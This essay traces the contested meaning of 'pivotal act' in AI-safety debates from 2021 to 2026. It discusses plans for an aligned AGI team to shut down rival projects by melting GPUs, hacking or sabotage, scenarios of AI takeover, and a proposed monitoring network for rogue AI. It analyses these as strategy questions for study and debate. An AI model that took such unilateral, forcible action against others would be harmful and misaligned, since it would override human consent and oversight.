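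In the comments, a reply evidently written by Yudkowsky explains that melting the existing GPUs would not be enough, but that the nanomachines would count as pivotal if they also prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development until someone chose to unlock it. Other readers doubted that the ban would hold, because ordinary processors can do much of the same work and chip designers could study what the nanomachines look for and disguise their next product. The reply was that further moves might be necessary, but a group with such machines would be able to make them.

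One commenter expected the nearest government to arrest the team and seize its AGI as soon as the melting began. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not see how anyone would realistically get into a position to carry out the melting, even if alignment were solved. The best he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. The commenter replied that larger powers would be very tempted to take the AGI from such a small state. The commenter had not realized until then that Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act had a large political component, and advised him to mention the political problem on the Arbital page.

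### The edit of 16 November

The new definition came out of the same discussion. Rob Bensinger quoted the Arbital page to show a reader that "pivotal" had a specific meaning, then complained about that meaning. In the conversations he had seen, people used the word when asking what could end the acute risk period, so they meant only good acts. He thought destroying the world was drastically easier than saving it, so his answer to how hard pivotal acts tend to be would change greatly if ways of destroying it counted. Yudkowsky had proposed "pivotal achievement" for the good kind, but Bensinger hadn't seen people use it much. He rarely needed a word for both kinds together.

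Yudkowsky agreed to let him change the page, and Bensinger edited it on 16 November 2021.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| What "pivotal" covers | Events, good or bad, that will make a large difference a billion years later | Actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later |
| Effect on the gameboard | Settles a win or a loss, drastically changes the probability of either, or changes the conditions that decide between them | Settles a win, or drastically increases the probability of one |
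| Name for the good kind | "Pivotal achievement", which few people used | "Pivotal act", with "pivotal achievement" and "astronomical achievement" as synonyms |
| Name for the bad kind | "Pivotal catastrophe" | "Existential catastrophe" or "x-catastrophe" |
| Name for both together | "Pivotal event" | "Astronomically significant event" or "a-event" |
| Deprecated terms | None | "Pivotal event" and "pivotal catastrophe" |
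| An advanced agent is able to cause | A pivotal event, positive or negative | An astronomically significant event, positive or negative |

The old page supports Bensinger's complaint. When Yudkowsky explained there what a limited AI would be for, he had to write "pivotal positive accomplishment", because "pivotal" alone would have included the end of the world. In the version LessWrong hosts today, the same sentence uses "pivotal act" instead.

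The edit also had a drawback: people could previously call an event pivotal without agreeing on whether it would turn out well, but since 2021 the word has implied success. If a team melts the world's GPUs and this starts a nuclear war that ends civilization, the team has caused an existential catastrophe, and its plan was never a pivotal act. The page has no term for an attempted pivotal act, although most of the arguments in 2022 were about attempts and the people who might make them.

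The page also doesn't classify lucky accidents clearly. If a solar storm destroyed most of the world's chips and researchers used the delay to solve alignment, the storm would be a good event but nobody's action. The page defines astronomically significant events as pivotal acts and existential catastrophes together, which would exclude the storm. A few lines later, though, it describes current usage as referring to "good events", which would include it.

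The old sense remains elsewhere on Arbital, in the static copy's title and the old teaser. The dilemma page's link to "pivotal events" now leads to a page where that term is deprecated.

### Critch against shutting down rivals by force

Andrew Critch's *Pivotal act intentions*, published in April 2022, criticized plans in which a development team uses a safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. The team might hack its competitors and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, generate media campaigns to get them closed, or threaten them until they give up. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported something like this, and more who joked about it without making their real opinion clear.

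He argued that such a plan does harm years before anyone has an AGI to carry it out. A team that recruits people willing to attack the rest of the industry will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the team grows, its members will start to distrust each other too. If it obtains a powerful system, it will feel pressure to act before its competitors can defend themselves. Those competitors will hear about the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and race harder.

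Critch also disputed the reasoning behind the plan. He accepted that unaligned AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denied that the first team should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. He argued that well before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology.

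This shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, but it is weaker as a reason for optimism, because it relies on the outsiders being convinced in time and on their regulations working in every country that matters.

Critch thought humanity should develop hardware-destroying technology, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics, for use against a runaway AI or a reckless state. But he objected to AGI companies being the ones to plan it.

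The kind of act Critch criticises matches only one of the good events on Arbital's original list, the prevention of hostile superintelligences, and Yudkowsky had specified that this should cause only acceptable collateral damage. Neither making people smarter nor uploading fifty researchers requires breaking into anyone's data centre. Critch's points about property and sabotage therefore do not apply to the uploads, but some of his other worries do, since a company that learned of a rival's plan to run researchers at 10,000 times normal speed would have good reason to hurry.

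The dispute is partly about the word. Critch was using "pivotal act" the way the people around him did, and Yudkowsky had encouraged that usage by making melted GPUs his standard example. But the dispute is mostly about strategy, because the people Critch had met would still want to shut down their rivals whatever the plan was called.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without arguing that they were worse than the difficulty of getting all the major governments to carry out an effective pivotal act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the intentions leading up to it, and that nobody could build a project capable of such an act without causing a lot of trouble along the way. Both points seem right to me, but neither establishes which route is harder.

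Another reader said that any realistic plan needs some technical and some political ability, and that having less of one means needing more of the other. At the extremes, someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need little technology. Critch liked this and added that technical ability mostly helps people act alone, while political ability helps them act with others' consent.

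### "AGI Ruin" and the missing weak act

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, from June 2022, lists dozens of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. It describes a pivotal act as a large task that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". This is narrower than the definition he had approved seven months earlier. Uploading researchers would qualify under the new definition only if the uploads then stopped the other projects. Anyone who took "pivotal act" to mean stopping all rivals could now cite Yudkowsky.

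He expects that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five more projects will be able to as well. If the leader builds only weak, safe systems, he argues, the others will destroy the world anyway, because such systems cannot stop them. He concludes that the leader has to align a system that can do one very large thing.

He then denies that there are any "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts weak enough for an AI to do safely but strong enough to stop every other AGI. If a weak system could do such a thing, people could probably do it now. They can't, because other people of about the same ability oppose them. To overcome that opposition, they need a system that can find solutions they were nowhere near finding, and he thinks weakness alone would not make such a system safe.

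Critch and Yudkowsky meant the same thing by the term but disagreed entirely about strategy. Critch quoted the passage about weak acts, agreed with it, and saw it as the reason nobody should try to get the whole result from a single actor. Yudkowsky concluded from the same passage that somebody must align a very powerful system.

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list later that month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that it could arrive soon and without a clear warning. But he doubted that an aligned AI would have to perform a pivotal act to stop anyone from building an unaligned one.

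The alternative described in a comment elsewhere, evidently also his, is to have aligned AI do many kinds of ordinary and extraordinary work. It would run factories, write software and manage armies about as well as unaligned AI could, so that most of humanity could hold its own against a smaller coalition using unaligned systems. It would also advance alignment research and help laboratories negotiate and enforce agreements.

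None of these contributions has to be pivotal, so Arbital's test would reject most of them if it judged each one separately. Christiano's disagreement is still about strategy, and it depends on whether attack is much easier than defence. A large, well-equipped majority is fairly safe if an unaligned AI needs roughly as many resources as its opponents to defeat them. But if the AI can win with a hundredth of their resources, for instance by designing a plague, owning 99 per cent of the factories offers little protection, and somebody has to prevent such an AI from existing.

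Christiano also agreed with Yudkowsky that the world might respond unproductively even if everyone recognized the danger. That is a problem for Critch's approach too, because it depends on outsiders responding sensibly once they see the evidence.

### Acts and processes

Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, followed on 17 June. He now described a pivotal act as any single, large act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one. This definition covers uploading as well as sabotage, so his objection had shifted from the use of force to reliance on one actor. He did not predict that a process spread over many states and companies would succeed, but he thought it would be safer than a single act because it would not change the whole world at once. He also thought it would be easier, since it would alarm fewer people and would not require a laboratory staffed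 by people who think like villains.

Critch's example was a more secure internet with a network of devices that shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant, who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and a plan can sound less scary just because it is vague. The challenge is fair, though Critch had called the example a simplified placeholder and asked readers to set aside whether it would work.

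A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems took the engineering more seriously. Many well-known attacks work only if the target runs the attacker's code, and people can build systems that never do. The monitoring network is harder to protect because it has to read whatever traffic a rogue AI sends. The commenter sketched a design in which a cluster of computers inspects the traffic and sends encrypted alerts in a fixed format to an isolated supervisor. A person reviews each alert before anything happens.

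The commenter concluded that the network's main weakness might be detection rather than hacking, because nobody knows how to recognize a rogue AI. If the network checked 10,000 data centres once a day and raised a false alarm once in a million checks, it would still raise three or four a year. Each might lead to an attack on somebody's property, possibly in another country. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce these errors but let more rogue AIs through.

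Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes and said people should choose one if it turned out to be the best option. But he expected something more local and act-like to be necessary, and he worried that extra steps and participants would hide a plan's flaws and slow it down. He was the most persistent defender of pivotal acts in the thread, though he preferred fast uploads to melting GPUs, the act Critch had attacked in April.

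Bensinger distinguished between a project that is "safer" because it is less likely to cause a disaster itself and one that is "safer" because it makes a disaster less likely overall. When American regulators restricted Covid tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the lack of testing. Similarly, a careful AGI project that adds partners and procedures may avoid doing damage but still lose to a careless one. Bensinger favoured slowing the whole field, but not slowing the most careful project while it was aligning its AGI.

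His main complaint, though, was that Critch was encouraging people to shun the concept and anyone who spoke well of it. If there were a 10 per cent chance that humanity would need a pivotal act, he argued, making the subject shameful would leave people unprepared in the cases where they needed to have thought about it for years.

Whether this is right depends on how much harm the discussion itself does. Suppose a pivotal act is necessary in a tenth of all cases, and open discussion raises the chance of success in those cases from 10 to 20 per cent. That adds one percentage point to the overall chance of success. If the same discussion makes companies race and lowers the chance of success by two points in all the other cases, the racing reduces the overall chance by 1.8 points. In his first post, Critch largely argued that this second effect is real. Bensinger did not estimate its size.

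Another commenter, probably Jan Kulveit again, estimated a chance of about 2 to 5 per cent that the solution would be acts planned as pivotal acts. Bensinger gave the same range for pivotal processes, assuming that something does save the future. He proposed that each side publicly treat the other's option as worth evaluating, while stating how unlikely it considered that option.

One reader thought the argument about intentions was irrelevant, because a company with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI would talk the company out of a bad plan or into a good one. That may be true once the AGI is working, but Critch was concerned with the years before then, when frightened competitors have no AGI to advise them.

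Another reader asked whether a comment would count as a pivotal act if it shifted the discussion and this eventually led to humanity solving alignment. It would count under the billion-year test, because it would have made an enormous positive difference. Yudkowsky would presumably say no, since nobody could have shown beforehand that the comment would lead directly to a win. His examples all have effects that people can foresee, but the one-sentence definition does not require this.

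### An act that buys little time

By late 2024, most people in these discussions used "pivotal act" to mean shutting down all competing AI projects. Thomas Cederborg collected examples of this usage from Critch, Wentworth, Yudkowsky and others while defending the original title of his post, "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time". The post is now called *Shutting down all competing AI projects* (2024).

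Cederborg supposes that a limited AI has removed every outside competitor. The people in charge may still have to hurry because of pressure from within the surviving project, which he calls internal time pressure. They could then launch an AI with a badly chosen goal before anyone notices the flaw. He therefore argues that people should start analysing possible goals now rather than count on having time later.

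In the comments he gives a fuller example. Someone launches an AI that permanently stops all other projects, with the UN Security Council's approval, and leaves the choice of the final AI's goal to a worldwide vote. One candidate is to add up everyone's preferences after rescaling them to have equal variance. This looks fair, and voters have very little time to find the flaw. In this population, it would create a successor that gently works to reduce both suffering and the number of people. Everybody lives for centuries in great comfort, and humanity dies out over a few dozen generations without anyone objecting.

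Without the first AI, some other system would almost certainly have killed everyone, so launching it drastically increased the probability of a win. The launch therefore meets Arbital's definition, though it gained almost no time.

Wentworth had objected to the original title. He wrote that something which doesn't buy ample time is not a pivotal act, and he cited Arbital's warning against watering down the term. Martin Randall pointed out that Arbital's page contains no such requirement, and Wentworth marked his agreement, but other readers kept voting for Wentworth's first comment. The dispute was purely about the word, and it shows a weakness of such warnings, since Wentworth used this one to defend a definition that the page had never contained.

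Randall had asked Cederborg to keep the title, but Cederborg changed it anyway, for a different reason. He had not meant to imply that launching the limited AI was good, which the term "pivotal act" has implied since the 2021 edit. Another commenter observed that people may not be able to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal. The same is true of any term that includes success in its definition.

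People were still linking to both sides of the 2022 dispute years later. A September 2025 comment cites Critch's proposal of pivotal processes, and a May 2026 post on using brain-computer interfaces to enhance intelligence links to Raemon's complaint. Enhancement was on Arbital's first list, so the older, wider sense was still in use. Vanessa Kosoy prefers the term "AI defense system" because it leaves open what form the defence takes.

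### Would a treaty count?

MIRI had turned from research to policy by 2024, and Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This was a considerable change from 2021, when Yudkowsky said that no act within human reach seemed enough.

A commenter in an undated exchange gave one reason for such a change, saying that alignment did not seem tractable enough for humanity to rely on aligned AI to save it. The commenter therefore argued that people should hold back AI development and work on human enhancement until a later generation was better placed to solve the problem. The other participant no longer favoured AI-enabled pivotal acts either.

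Arbital's definition does not require a pivotal act to involve an AI. In 2022 Wentworth spoke of governments implementing one jointly, and Oliver Habryka later described MIRI's campaign for a ban as work on a pivotal act. Critch could call the treaty a pivotal process if each state passed and enforced its own part of the agreement. In this respect, MIRI's policy is closer to his proposal than to melting GPUs. MIRI also has to answer the questions Yudkowsky asked Critch about who monitors the computers and what happens to a country that refuses.

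Yudkowsky's original list counts a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case. An AI treaty would presumably be easier to agree on than such a government, but also easier to leave. If the government is only borderline, an ordinary treaty should not qualify automatically. Yudkowsky gives a reason for doubt in *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that when powerful actors all hold back together, they only delay the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops completely worldwide.

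How long the treaty lasts therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome today and would have a 60 per cent chance after twenty years of uninterrupted research, and that a treaty which collapses early achieves nothing. If the treaty has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 36 per cent chance of lasting the twenty years, and the chance of a good outcome rises to 28 per cent. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, it has an 82 per cent chance of lasting, and the chance of a good outcome rises to 51 per cent. The treaty with the lower risk looks pivotal and the other is debatable, although both could have the same text when signed.

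A halt that lasted until people knew how to proceed safely would pass the test from the 2021 comments, because it would suspend AGI development pending an unlock. Other proposals aim for less. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen called in July 2026 for a deal between all the major powers to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. They want society to use the extra time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence raises. By Arbital's definition, the deal would be pivotal only if the extra years made a good outcome drastically more likely.
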